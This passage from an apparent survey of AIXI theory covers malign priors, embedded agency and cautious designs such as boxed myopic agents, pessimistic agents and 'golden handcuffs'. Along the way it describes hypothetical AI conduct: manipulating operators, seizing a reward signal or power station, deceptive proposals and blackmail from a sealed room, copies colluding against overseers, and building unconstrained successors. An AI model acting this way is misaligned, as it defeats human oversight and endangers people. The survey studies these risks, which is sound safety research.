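The bound limits how many errors the predictor makes, but not when it makes them. Someone in another world who can choose the moment needs only one error. If a single false answer from the sealed room persuades people to run a hostile program, the predictor will drop the hypothesis as soon as the true answer arrives, but the program will already be running. A commenter on Wyeth's post similarly argued that agents in the prior can stay well below the bound and save their errors for when they are useful. Christiano accepts that the problem would be unimportant if people got feedback on every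 important decision and had time to recover from a bad one.

AIXI is more vulnerable to manipulation than a predictor because it never tests its predictions about actions it avoids. Suppose AIXI puts most of its weight on worlds whose inhabitants will cut its reward to 0 forever unless it builds a certain machine. If it builds the machine, its rewards continue as usual, as the direct hypothesis also predicted. The threat can therefore control AIXI's behavior without producing any observed error, much as a dogmatic prior does.

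Wyeth expects the danger to fade. The inhabitants can only target moments with short descriptions, and because there are few of these, they become rarer as time passes. Each such moment that passes without interference is evidence against manipulation. However, the danger could take many years to fade, and Wei Dai suggests that simulators could keep replacing used simulations with fresh ones that match our history so far. Wyeth lists several more conditions the other world would have to meet and guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". That seems reasonable, since every step has to succeed and the case for several is little more than a guess. But his conclusion is still weak assurance for someone who plans to hand an important decision to such a predictor.

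### An early form of inner misalignment

In this argument, a system searching for good predictors finds one that is itself an agent with different goals. Researchers now worry about a similar problem in trained neural networks, called inner misalignment. Cohen says that people first conceived of inner misalignment in the AIXI framework, though he doubts that it is a likely problem for highly advanced agents. Wyeth has suggested that a manipulative hypothesis with too much weight could give AIXI a lasting false belief about where its reward comes from. AIXI would still be maximizing expected reward, but an observer might think it had learned the wrong goal.

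Some recent contributors think the argument does not depend on Solomonoff's prior. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, calls the prior "not particularly load-bearing" and makes a more general argument without it. Kosoy thinks the argument applies to any AI that prefers simple explanations, has hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations, and can reason well enough about possible simulators. An AI with such hypotheses has to explain why it receives this particular stream of data, and being the target of a simulation is a short explanation. She expects a robust defence to require hypotheses about the whole world, with the AI as one part of it.

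## The critique from embedded agency and the attempts to answer it

AIXI has no hypotheses in which its own actions are produced inside the world it models. One of the programs it uses as hypotheses may simulate a whole planet, including a robot with a chip in its head, but the agent's actions always come from outside the simulation. A real machine would be an embedded agent, one that is part of the world it reasons about and made of the same stuff. Critics argue that AIXI is therefore the wrong ideal for real machines.

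People often conflate two complaints about embedded agency. The first is that AIXI's hypotheses treat its actions as inputs from outside the environment, so none of them can describe someone damaging, copying or altering the computation that chooses those actions. The second is that AIXI is not among its own hypotheses, so it cannot fully model another agent as capable as itself. Researchers have answered the second complaint more successfully, at least for agents with unlimited computing power.

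### Playing a game and living in one

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Nothing in the game can alter him, so he never has to think about himself. AIXI is a good theory of an agent in this position. Emmy, by contrast, acts in the real world. That world contains her, so she can't store a complete model of it, and she is made of parts that the world can break and that she could rebuild.

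Demski and Garrabrant argue that Emmy, who is part of her environment, faces different kinds of problems from Alexei, who is outside his, and that a closer approximation of AIXI would not solve them. They don't mind that nobody can run AIXI, and compare themselves to a computer scientist defending an abstract model against a programmer's complaint that it is too slow.

The usual illustration is a robot that runs a good approximation of AIXI and holds an anvil over its own processor. A person can see that dropping the anvil would end the robot's thinking, but AIXI evaluates the drop with a formula that assumes it will keep receiving percepts and choosing the best action until the end of its lifetime. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014), an invented dialogue with a defender of AIXI, argues that no experience could correct this assumption. Even if the robot had a sensor that read its own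 memory chips and learned to predict the readings perfectly, it would still assume that AIXI's formula, applied to its true history, will determine its next action.

AIXI can at least represent the end of its experience, since some of its programs stop printing. Bensinger discusses such programs in a shorter version of the dialogue, also called *The Problem with AIXI*, and expects AIXI to give them too little weight. He argues that a program that keeps printing after the anvil falls is simpler than one that prints the same history and then stops under a rule that has never applied before. He compares AIXI to someone who has had several bizarre toaster accidents in one morning and should expect another, but has little reason to think that the next slice of toast will end the universe.

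Damage short of death is harder for AIXI to represent. If a blow to the head left the robot running but made it choose badly, a program that stops printing would not describe what had happened.

### When thinking has side effects

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, gives an example in which the agent is not injured. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or crack the box open and take all ten, but cracking it requires an enormous calculation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. An agent that immediately takes one prize gets a reward of 1. An agent that first spends an hour on the calculation, overheats, and then tries to take one prize gets 0.

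The two agents took the same action and got different rewards. An environment in AIXI's sense receives only the action, so none of AIXI's hypotheses can describe this game.

Soares also announced the report on a forum as So8res. In the comments on that post, *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* (So8res, 2015), one reader asked whether heat sensors could bring this information into the agent's percepts. They would help somewhat, since AIXI could learn that hot agents lose their prizes and might move to a colder room. But its actions don't include thinking less, so it can't even consider abandoning the calculation when the temperature rises, as an embedded agent could.

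### Could AIXI learn to protect its hardware?

The defender in Bensinger's dialogue proposes to train the robot. Its trainers could lower its reward a little whenever it lifts the anvil, or hold a magnet to one of its fuses so that it sees its arm slow down. The defender argues that after enough of these barely safe lessons, the robot would protect its hardware, whatever it believed about its mind.

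Bensinger replies that the robot would learn what its trainers consider dangerous, and would ignore any hazard they hadn't foreseen. Small punishments would also teach it to expect only small punishments, so if it suspected a huge reward at the foot of a cliff, it might still jump to find out. It would notice that punishment comes only when somebody's hand is near the button. Once alone, it could test whether approaching the cliff edge still brings punishment, and would find that it doesn't.

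These objections work well against training by punishment, but are weaker against lessons that come from the damage itself. The magnet slows the arm whether or not anyone is watching. One commenter on Bensinger's essay imagines an agent that runs on several machines in different cities, which share their data. Suppose there are ten machines, and each produces a reward of 1 per day. If one breaks, the agent loses its sight and its arms in that city, and its daily reward falls to 9. It needs no idea of a self to guard the machines, because it can value them as a farmer values fields, for what they produce. The simple rule "1 per working machine" also correctly predicts a reward of 0 once the last machine breaks.

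A robot with one processor has less evidence. Two hypotheses might fit everything it has seen, one in which crushing the processor ends its rewards and one in which they continue. If the physical laws that describe crushed cameras also cover crushed processors, the second hypothesis has to state an exception. If that takes 20 bits, AIXI starts with odds of about a million to one that the anvil would end its rewards, and it puts the anvil down. But if Bensinger is right that the end of experience needs the extra rule, the same 20 bits make AIXI equally confident that it would survive. Its experience so far can't settle which hypothesis is true, just as it can't settle what would happen at a cliff the robot has always avoided.

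Nobody has calculated these lengths, which also depend on the choice of universal machine. So the anvil argument and the reply to it show that AIXI might destroy itself or might learn not to, but not which it would do. Bensinger accepts that the question is partly open, writing in the comments that his criticism is very wrong if AIXI starts without a conception of death "but eventually arrives at one".

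Another commenter points out that children also make anvil-type mistakes, and survive because their parents watch them. Bensinger answers that a newborn lacks data, whereas no amount of data can correct AIXI's prior.

He is right about at least one kind of tampering. Suppose engineers fit an electrode that sometimes makes the robot press the right button when it has chosen left. Under the usual definition of AIXI, its history then records that it pressed right, so it learns what the right button does but nothing about the electrode. One proposed modification has the agent recompute, at every step, what it would have chosen throughout its past, and treat any difference from its recorded actions as the environment's effect on its choices. If it chose left 1,000 times and its hand went right on 100 of them, always with the electrode switched on, then "the electrode changes my presses" becomes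 an ordinary hypothesis about the environment. The agent then has a reason to guard its processor, since anything that scrambles its presses may reduce its reward. But somebody has to teach it this without destroying it, and a real machine could only approximate the ideal agent's choices.

### The five-dollar problem

Letting the agent include itself in its model of the world would make choosing difficult. AIXI compares two actions by giving each to its programs as input. But an agent that can predict its own behaviour already knows which action it will take, so the other action has a probability of 0. Calculating the expected reward given that other action means dividing by zero.

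Demski and Garrabrant illustrate a stranger failure with an agent that can take either \$5 or \$10. The agent knows its own source code and looks for proofs about what each choice would bring. It makes whichever choice it proves pays more, and takes the \$10 if it finds no proof. Suppose it finds a proof of the sentence "If I take the \$5, I get \$5, and if I take the \$10, I get nothing." It then takes the \$5, which makes the first half true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.

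A proof of the sentence would therefore make it true, and the agent can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, any sentence with this property has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the \$5. AIXI can't make this mistake because it has no model of itself to reason about, so the boundary that critics want to remove also keeps AIXI's choices well defined.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

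In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analyse the most direct way of putting AIXI inside its world. Their agent, joint AIXI, predicts its own actions by the same rules it uses to predict its percepts. Others had usually assumed such an agent would fail, but had not proved it.

Each hypothesis $\nu_i$ now generates the whole history, actions included. If $h$ is the history so far, joint AIXI predicts the next percept with

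$$\xi^U(e_t \mid h, a_t) = \sum_i w_i(h, a_t)\,\nu_i(e_t \mid h, a_t)$$

The weight $w_i$ depends on how well $\nu_i$ predicts the agent's actions and percepts, including the action $a_t$ that the agent is considering. In ordinary AIXI, considering an action doesn't change the weights.

Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, the robot's circuits work, it presses left 90% of the time, and pressing left gives a reward of 1. In the other, its circuits are faulty, it presses left 10% of the time, and pressing left gives no reward. Ordinary AIXI values pressing left at 0.5. When joint AIXI considers pressing left, it treats that action as evidence that the circuits work, raises the probability that they do to 0.9, and values pressing left at 0.9. Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory.

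Demski and Garrabrant describe a trap for agents that reason like this. Suppose an agent is confident that it almost always takes the left path, and that it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, with disastrous results. It therefore expects disaster on the right and goes left, which confirms its prediction about itself. The right-hand path may be safe, but as with a dogmatic prior, the agent never finds out because it never tries the alternative.

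Wyeth and Hutter's main negative result concerns a world that repeats the agent's last action as its next percept. Ordinary AIXI learns this easily. If the copying rule has a starting weight of $2^{-10}$, the probability that AIXI assigns to an entire run of correct percepts never falls below $2^{-10}$, however long the run. For joint AIXI, some infinite sequence of actions drives this probability to 0. For example, if the agent assigns the correct percept only a 90% chance on 100 occasions, the probability of the whole run falls by a factor of nearly 40,000, and this sequence of actions keeps producing such lapses forever. Joint AIXI can fail to learn the copying rule because its hypotheses must also predict the actions, and a hypothesis that predicts the actions better can gain weight even if it predicts the percepts worse.

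Wyeth and Hutter then normalize the agent's predictions, rescaling the probabilities of the possible next symbols to sum to 1. With this change, the agent learns to predict every deterministic environment that keeps returning percepts, even if an adversary chooses all the agent's actions. Whether it can also learn to predict environments that involve chance is an open problem.

This contrast suggests what goes wrong in the copying world. After rescaling, the wrong percept's share of the probability shrinks to zero, so the probability that the original agent does not assign to the correct percept must go mostly to receiving no percept at all. If missing probability means death, joint AIXI keeps predicting its own death in a world that only copies its actions.

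Wyeth and Hutter caution that an adversary picks the harmful actions in their proof, whereas a deployed joint AIXI would choose its own and might never produce such a sequence. The harmful sequences have to be uncomputable, but AIXI's own choices are uncomputable too, so this requirement does not stop it from producing one. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would learn to behave well in ordinary environments.

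Even if it did, Joint AIXI might not avoid the anvil. It can predict that a crushed processor will send no more commands, but it doesn't use this prediction when it plans, because it still assumes that it will pick the best action at every later step.

### An agent made of bits on the world's tape

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed the boundary between agent and environment altogether in their 2012 paper "Space-Time Embedded Intelligence". In their earlier work, the environment could rewrite an agent's code, but a computer outside the environment still ran it. In the most extreme model of the 2012 paper, as Wyeth and Hutter describe it, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe, and the laws of that universe determine everything that happens to it.

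An agent like this can't choose its actions from outside the universe, so the theory is about which bits a designer should write at the start. Demski and Garrabrant object that the designer must then be a superintelligence that thinks about the universe from outside. Soares grants that the model describes the problem human designers face, but adds that it explains little about learning, because it needs a prior that already expresses the designer's beliefs about the environment. Wyeth and Hutter think it seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. All three objections are fair, though relying on an outside designer is less of a defect in engineering than in philosophy, since people do write a machine's first program from outside the machine.

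### Why AIXI cannot model an equal

If two AIXI agents interact, each is part of the other's environment. AIXI's hypotheses are all computable but AIXI itself is not, so neither agent's hypotheses include the environment it is in. This violates realizability, the assumption behind most theorems about AIXI.

An agent with limited computing power has the same problem. Soares imagines a predictor that considers only programs up to a certain length that take at most $t$ steps per turn. Running them all takes the predictor more than $t$ steps per turn. Simulating any world that contains the predictor therefore also takes more than $t$ steps per turn, so the predictor assigns probability 0 to its own existence.

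Demski and Garrabrant point out that a universal predictor keeps one guarantee even when its hypotheses don't include the truth. Its total loss, counted in bits of surprise, is at most 100 bits higher than that of any program with a starting weight of $2^{-100}$. AIXI would therefore still predict its twin about as well in the long run as the best computable predictor could.

An agent can still fail to settle on a hypothesis if none of its hypotheses is true. Suppose it considers only two coins, one that lands heads a third of the time and one that lands heads two thirds of the time, but the real coin is fair. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the second coin, and each tail halves them. The agent will at some point favour the second coin by a thousand to one, later favour the first just as strongly, and keep switching between them. An agent with no true hypothesis can also estimate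 hidden causes just as poorly. Existing optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realizability.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google, explains why adding the missing hypothesis doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each of two players has a list of strategies that the other might use, and works out the best reply to it. If the first player's reply is missing from the second player's list, adding it changes what the second player expects. This changes the second player's best reply, which may now be missing from the first player's list. Adding that reply changes the first player's strategy in turn, and so on. To avoid this, the lists have to contain from the start the best replies of players who use those same lists.

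This is called the grain-of-truth problem. A solution would have each player give some positive weight to the other's true strategy. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that such players learn to predict each other in a repeated game and come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing strategy alone.

### An oracle that answers questions about itself

Players can't solve the problem by simulating each other. If Ann's program runs Bob's program to see what he will do, and Bob's runs Ann's, neither finishes. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a different method, based on an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can ask the oracle whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, and that program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and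 no if it is below. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

Suppose Ann and Bob each show one side of a coin. Ann wins if the sides match, and Bob wins if they differ. Each program asks the oracle whether the other player shows heads with a probability greater than 1/2. Ann shows heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no, while Bob does the opposite. To find the oracle's answers, one can try each possibility:

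| Answer to Ann | Ann shows | Answer to Bob | Bob shows | Is the answer to Ann correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | Heads | Yes | Tails | No, because Bob never shows heads |
| Always no | Tails | No | Heads | No, because Bob always shows heads |
| Yes 70% of the time | Heads 70% of the time | Yes | Tails | No, because the oracle may not randomize here |
| Yes half the time | Heads half the time | Yes half the time | Heads half the time | Yes |

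Only the last row is consistent. Ann shows heads with a probability of exactly 1/2, so the oracle may randomize its answer to Bob. Bob does the same, so it may also randomize its answer to Ann. Both players toss a fair coin, which is the Nash equilibrium of this game, although neither program contains any reference to equilibria. An ordinary computer would run into a paradox here, but the oracle avoids it by randomizing.

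The same device lets AIXI choose its actions. Suppose actions $a$ and $b$ have values $V(a)$ and $V(b)$, both between 0 and 1. Consider a program that outputs 1 with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + V(a) - V(b)\big)$. If $V(a)$ is 0.7 and $V(b)$ is 0.5, this probability is 0.6. The agent asks the oracle whether the probability exceeds 1/2, gets the answer yes, and takes $a$. If the two actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random. The agent is now itself a program that consults an oracle, so if its hypotheses include every such program, they include worlds that contain other agents like it.

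Researchers at MIRI built this version of AIXI in 2015, according to Wyeth and Hutter, who call it reflective AIXI and consider it an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated) approach to embeddedness". It also avoids joint AIXI's failure in the copying world. Its hypotheses now include the process that generates its actions, so it has no reason to treat those actions as an adversary's.

In 2016 Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, meaning that an algorithm's successive guesses eventually settle on the right answer, though we can't tell when they have. Reflective AIXI is therefore easier to approximate than the original AIXI, for which only the ε-versions are limit computable. In 2025 Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor extended the work to all computable extensive-form games, in which players can move one after another, whether or not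 the players know the game. Meulemans and colleagues say that these two papers solved the grain-of-truth problem for agents that treat their own policies as separate from the world.

The solution assumes that every player consults the same oracle, but it does not specify which one, and the choice can matter. Suppose two drivers each want to be on the same side of the road as the other, and each uses the oracle to predict where the other will drive. Different oracles can consistently lead both to drive on the left, both to drive on the right, or each to toss a coin, in which case they collide half the time. Reflective AIXI's behaviour therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of oracle as well as the arbitrary choice of universal machine that AIXI already required.

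### Agents that are unsure of their own policy

Reflective AIXI still plans as if it will choose perfectly at every later step. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead predicts its own future actions, using a prior over its own policy as well as one over environments. It optimizes only its next action, choosing the one that would be best if it then behaved as predicted.

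Suppose one door leads to a guaranteed reward of 4, and a second leads to a room with two levers, where the correct lever gives a reward of 10 and the wrong one gives nothing. Self-AIXI knows which lever is correct, but expects to pull it only 30% of the time because a magnet in the room interferes with its arm. It therefore values the room at 3 and takes the first door. An agent that assumed it would always pull the correct lever would value the room at 10 and enter it. Self-AIXI can avoid an anvil for the same reason, if it has learned to expect useless actions from a crushed processor.

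This repair assumes that the agent's possible policies include an optimal one, which is another realizability assumption, this time about the agent itself. Wyeth and Hutter say that reflective oracles make this assumption easy to satisfy. Self-AIXI also treats its policy and its environment as independent, so it learns nothing about other agents from its own habits.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* drops that last assumption. Its agents' hypotheses are whole "universes", each describing the agent and its surroundings together. An agent can then use its own behaviour to predict agents that resemble it, such as other copies of the same AI model.

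The difference matters most in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If the other player's choice is independent of the agent's, defecting always scores higher. But suppose the agent thinks there is a probability $p$ that its opponent will make the same choice it does. Cooperating is then worth $3p$, and defecting is worth $p + 5(1-p)$. Cooperating is better if $p$ is above 5/7, or about 71%, and against an exact copy $p$ is 1.

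Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for short programs is enough to produce this kind of reasoning. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 2,000, while describing two copies takes little more than 1,000. A universal prior therefore favours universes whose inhabitants are alike. This could improve safety by helping copies of an AI avoid wasteful conflict, but copies assigned to watch each other might also cooperate against the people who assigned them.

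Instead of a reflective oracle, the framework uses a predictor called the Reflective Universal Inductor, which can reason consistently about universes whose agents use the same predictor. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a predictor exists and that agents with a grain of truth come close to an equilibrium in which each plays a best reply to its own beliefs. This guarantee is limited because those beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agent never takes. The agent that expected a disaster on the right-hand path was also following the best plan according to its beliefs. Agents converge to an equilibrium that reflects their true similarities only under further conditions.

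### Limited computing power and self-improvement

Demski and Garrabrant call reflective oracles a "very general solution" to the grain-of-truth problem, and they welcome that other agents no longer need special treatment. They still object that reflective agents have unlimited computing power and so know every consequence of their beliefs. A person, by contrast, can know all the rules of chess without knowing whether White wins with perfect play. This uncertainty is about logic, since answering the question requires no further observation of the board.

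To reweight a hypothesis by Bayes's rule, an agent must know what probability the hypothesis gave to the evidence, and an agent with limited computing power may be unable to work that out. It also can't solve the problem by starting with a rough prior over mathematical statements and updating on each new proof. Demski and Garrabrant explain that no computable prior agrees with all the consequences of a rich enough theory, so the agent's hypotheses leave out the true answer and its beliefs swing back and forth. Garrabrant and colleagues' logical induction, an early attempt at a replacement for Bayes's rule, requires only that the agent's beliefs be safe against bets that rely on quickly computable facts.

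Self-improvement is missing for the same reason. An agent that can already compute everything gains nothing from a faster processor, so we can't use reflective AIXI to predict how hard a real system would work to get one. *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, a forum discussion, considers connecting the output of the bounded agent AIXI*tl* to its own source code, and concludes that the result would no longer be AIXI*tl*. One participant adds that the resulting agent would start without a good model of self-modification and would very probably replace itself with something useless. The theorem that a realistic agent keeps its utility function applies to deliberate self-modification only if the agent knows what each change will do. A system that designs a successor more intelligent than itself can't know this by working through everything the successor would think.

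The two sides agree on this gap. Wyeth and Hutter call unlimited computation the main and serious limitation of reflective AIXI, and describe its treatment of recursive self-improvement as an open research question. But they think direct modifications of AIXI have been "seriously neglected", while Demski and Garrabrant want a theory of belief that assumes from the start that an agent is smaller than its world. Reflective oracles are a good reason to keep modifying AIXI, because they address its inability to model an equally powerful agent, which critics once treated as a basic flaw. No comparable result yet exists for an agent that must decide, with limited time to think, whether to trust a better version of itself.

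## Cautious agents built in the AIXI setting

AIXI has an incentive to take over its reward signal, and versions that explore enough to guarantee good long-run behaviour must eventually try every dangerous action. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and co-authors have looked for agents that learn and plan much as AIXI does, but with limits on what they will try. These designs don't require anyone to write down human values or list the disasters to avoid. In their exact form they are as impractical as AIXI, so the theorems show only what caution could achieve in principle.

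### An episode in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an agent whose computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps, and the agent tries to maximize only the current episode's rewards. If the operator asks to leave early, the door opens only after the agent has received a reward of 0 for every remaining step.

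Suppose BoMAI earns a reward of 0.8 per step in a 100-step episode. After step 40, it thinks of a way to persuade the operator to leave and seize a power station on its behalf. Leaving would end the episode, so BoMAI would lose 60 × 0.8 = 48 units of reward. It would gain nothing from the power station, because the episode's rewards would be final before the operator reached the corridor. Cohen's argument about the camera and the piece of paper concerned an agent with a long future to protect, whereas BoMAI has no reward to protect after the episode ends.

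At the start of each episode, BoMAI plans with the single most probable world-model. In some episodes a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses all the actions instead. The probability of this is proportional to the information the agent expects to gain. The agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can't keep asking for help at the same rate. If it starts with 1,000 bits of uncertainty and asks with a probability of 0.1 per expected bit, the squares of these probabilities add up to at most 100 on average, so the probability of asking is 10% or more in at most 10,000 episodes on average. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's. They suspect it would be far higher, since no human learns everything their observations could teach them.

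The agent must also learn from experience that influencing the outside world is useless. The operator's reward passes through a memory cell in the computer. In one possible world-model, the agent's reward is whatever that cell ends up holding, even if the value changes after the episode. An agent that believed this model might trick the operator into starting a process outside that later alters the cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this model has predicted every reward correctly, as Cohen's proximal explanation did.

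To steer the agent away from such models, Cohen and colleagues penalize memory use. Each world-model is a program with unlimited memory between episodes but only $\ell$ memory cells during an episode, and its starting weight includes the factor $\beta^\ell$, with β between 0 and 1. If outside events can't affect the current episode's rewards, the program can wait until the episode ends to work out what happened outside. Otherwise it has to simulate the outside world during the episode, which should take more memory. With β = 1/2, 20 extra cells reduce a model's weight about a millionfold.

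The theorem is that as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that from some episode onwards the agent always plans with a model that gives it no reason to influence the outside world. The proof assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, that the computer is free of tampering, and that every sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind uses more memory than the true one.

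This assumption about memory is the weakest premise. Cohen and colleagues support it with data from a leaderboard of reinforcement learning tasks, where the better programs used more memory in larger environments. This is weak evidence about models of a room and the world outside it. A dangerous model might describe the operator slightly less exactly than the true model and use the saved memory for a rough description of the outside world. A harsher penalty on memory use wouldn't help against such a model, because the penalty favours the true model only over models that need more memory. The guarantee also holds only in the long run. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent will learn that an open door ends its rewards long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

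An agent with no interest in the outside world has no reason to protect it. If the operator asks for a cancer drug, BoMAI will propose whichever drug earns the most reward before the episode ends, and a convincing proposal may still be a bad one. Cohen and colleagues consider such deception fixable, for example by asking the agent in the next episode for the best argument against its proposal. They take blackmail more seriously, but argue that the operator can defeat any threat by doing nothing, since the agent can act outside only through the operator. That argument doesn't help an operator who unknowingly carries a dangerous design out of the room. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) repeats a related objection by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, who argued in 2012 that isolation guarantees little if an AI is misaligned with its users.

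### Planning for the worst credible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) removes the room and changes how the agent plans. The agent ranks its world-models by credence and takes the most credible ones until their combined credence exceeds a fraction β, which here measures pessimism, not memory. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among those models.

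Suppose an agent has three world-models and can take a familiar action or a new one:

| World-model | Credence | Reward for the familiar action | Reward for the new action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.7 | 1 |
| B | 30% | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| C | 10% | 0.7 | 0 |

AIXI averages over all three models, values the new action at 0.87, and takes it. An agent with β = 0.8 considers only A and B, which cover 90% of its belief. The new action's worst-case value under those two models is 0.9, so this agent also takes it. An agent with β = 0.95 must also consider C, which lowers the worst-case value to 0, so it prefers the familiar action.

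An agent that plans for the worst case would rarely discover anything on its own, so it can defer to a mentor, who then takes control. At each step, it samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. It defers if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero.

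Their safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened before. The probability that the agent ever makes $E$ happen for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the starting weight of the true environment $\mu$, and $c_E$ is the relative weight of an imaginary environment that matches $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. The two environments predict the same percepts until $E$ happens, so experience before then doesn't change their relative weight. As long as the agent is pessimistic enough to consider the imaginary environment, its worst case for causing $E$ is 0, so it does something else, or calls the mentor if every option is that bad.

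The dogmatic prior made an agent useless by attaching a similar threat to every departure from one arbitrary policy. For the pessimistic agent, the threats cover every event that a fast enough program can recognize, but the agent can escape them by asking the mentor. The designers don't have to specify which events are bad. If the mentor would never cause a particular catastrophe, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause it either.

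The drawback is extreme caution. Suppose the agent has watched the mentor for long enough to give the true environment a weight of 1/2, and that describing $E$ takes 20 extra bits, so that $c_E$ is about one in a million. To keep the risk below 1%, the agent has to consider models that together hold all but about five billionths of its belief. Those models probably include one in which a harmless action ends in disaster.

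The proof also assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's policy, and that real rewards always stay above some positive minimum, so a reward of 0 occurs only in imaginary worlds. The hardest premise to meet in practice is that the mentor can be trusted in every situation, including those the agent has created. Cohen and Hutter illustrate the problem with a mentor who chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, where heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2. The agent learns to favour heads, however pessimistic it is. Someone watching the choices will eventually be 99% sure that the coin is biased, which would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice.

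By the theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent almost never causes this unprecedented event itself, so the mentor must usually make the final flip that convinces the observer. A mentor could be led to cause a more harmful event in the same way. Suppose a mentor has always run a factory that releases a little waste into a lake. The agent runs the factory harder, stops one barrel short of the amount that would kill the fish, and defers to the mentor, who then kills the fish by releasing the usual barrel.

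### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, preliminary version, April 2026) presents a simpler way to make an agent pessimistic. The agent maximizes expected reward over the universal mixture, as AIXI does. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a reward of $-L$ is also possible, for some large $L$. The title refers to the position of an agent used to rewards near 1, which has little to gain from a novel plan and a great deal to lose.

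Suppose $L$ is 1,000, and the agent can choose between a safe reward of 0.9 and a new action that it hopes will pay 1. If the new action has a probability $p$ of paying $-1{,}000$ instead, it is worth

$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot(-1000) = 1 - 1001\,p$$

This is less than 0.9 once $p$ exceeds about one in 10,000. An agent that thought 0 was the worst possible reward would accept a risk of up to 10%.

When even the best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, as a discounted average per step, a trusted mentor chooses the next action. In a one-step version, $L$ determines both thresholds:

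| Worst reward the agent considers possible | Risk at which it prefers a safe 0.9 to a hoped-for 1 | Risk at which the mentor takes over, if every option carries it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | Never |
| −10 | 0.9% | 18% |
| −1,000 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| −1,000,000 | 0.00001% | 0.0002% |

The agent is cautious because of its universal prior. For any event that a program can recognize, the prior contains hypotheses that agree with everything the agent has seen and predict a reward of $-L$ forever once the event happens. If these hypotheses make up at least 1/512 of the agent's belief and $L$ is 1,023, then as soon as the event occurs, the agent's expected value is at most 1 − 1,024/512 = −1, and the mentor takes over. The agent can foresee this drop, so it avoids causing the event.

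The safety theorem makes this general. Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes $E$ from the agent's history. There is a constant $C$ such that if

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

then the agent never causes $E$ before a mentor does. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's result, this guarantee is certain and doesn't depend on how complex the true environment is.

However, each additional bit in the description of $E$ doubles the required $L$. An event that takes 1,000 bits to recognize requires an $L$ of more than $10^{301}$, and an agent with that much to lose would give up the chance of a better reward to avoid almost any imaginable risk. The theorem is therefore useful only if the catastrophes that matter have short descriptions, which is its most doubtful premise. The program also has to recognize the catastrophe from the agent's own actions and percepts, even if the agent can't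 observe the damage.

The capability theorem compares the agent with several mentors. To learn from them, the agent also hands over control with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, for stretches that slowly lengthen. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually matches or beats the best mentor at almost all steps. For any small ε, the expected number of steps among the first $T$ at which it falls short by at least ε grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$. The proof requires that the true environment has a positive weight and never gives a negative reward.

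The share of time spent with mentors goes to zero, but slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, a random handover after a million steps lasts about 230 steps, and the agent acts for only about 100 steps between handovers, so the mentors are still in charge about 70% of the time. Their share falls to about 26% after a billion steps and 4% after a trillion. Ebtekar and Cohen chose this schedule to make the proof work, and a practical version might well use a faster one.

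They also point out that the agent treats good and bad novelty alike. If curing a disease would require abilities that no mentor has, the agent may never produce the cure. A more adventurous mentor would help, but someone would have to establish that such a mentor is safe. The agent might also build a successor without its constraints, which the mentor might be unable to stop. The theorem rules this out only if a short enough program can recognize the construction of such a successor.

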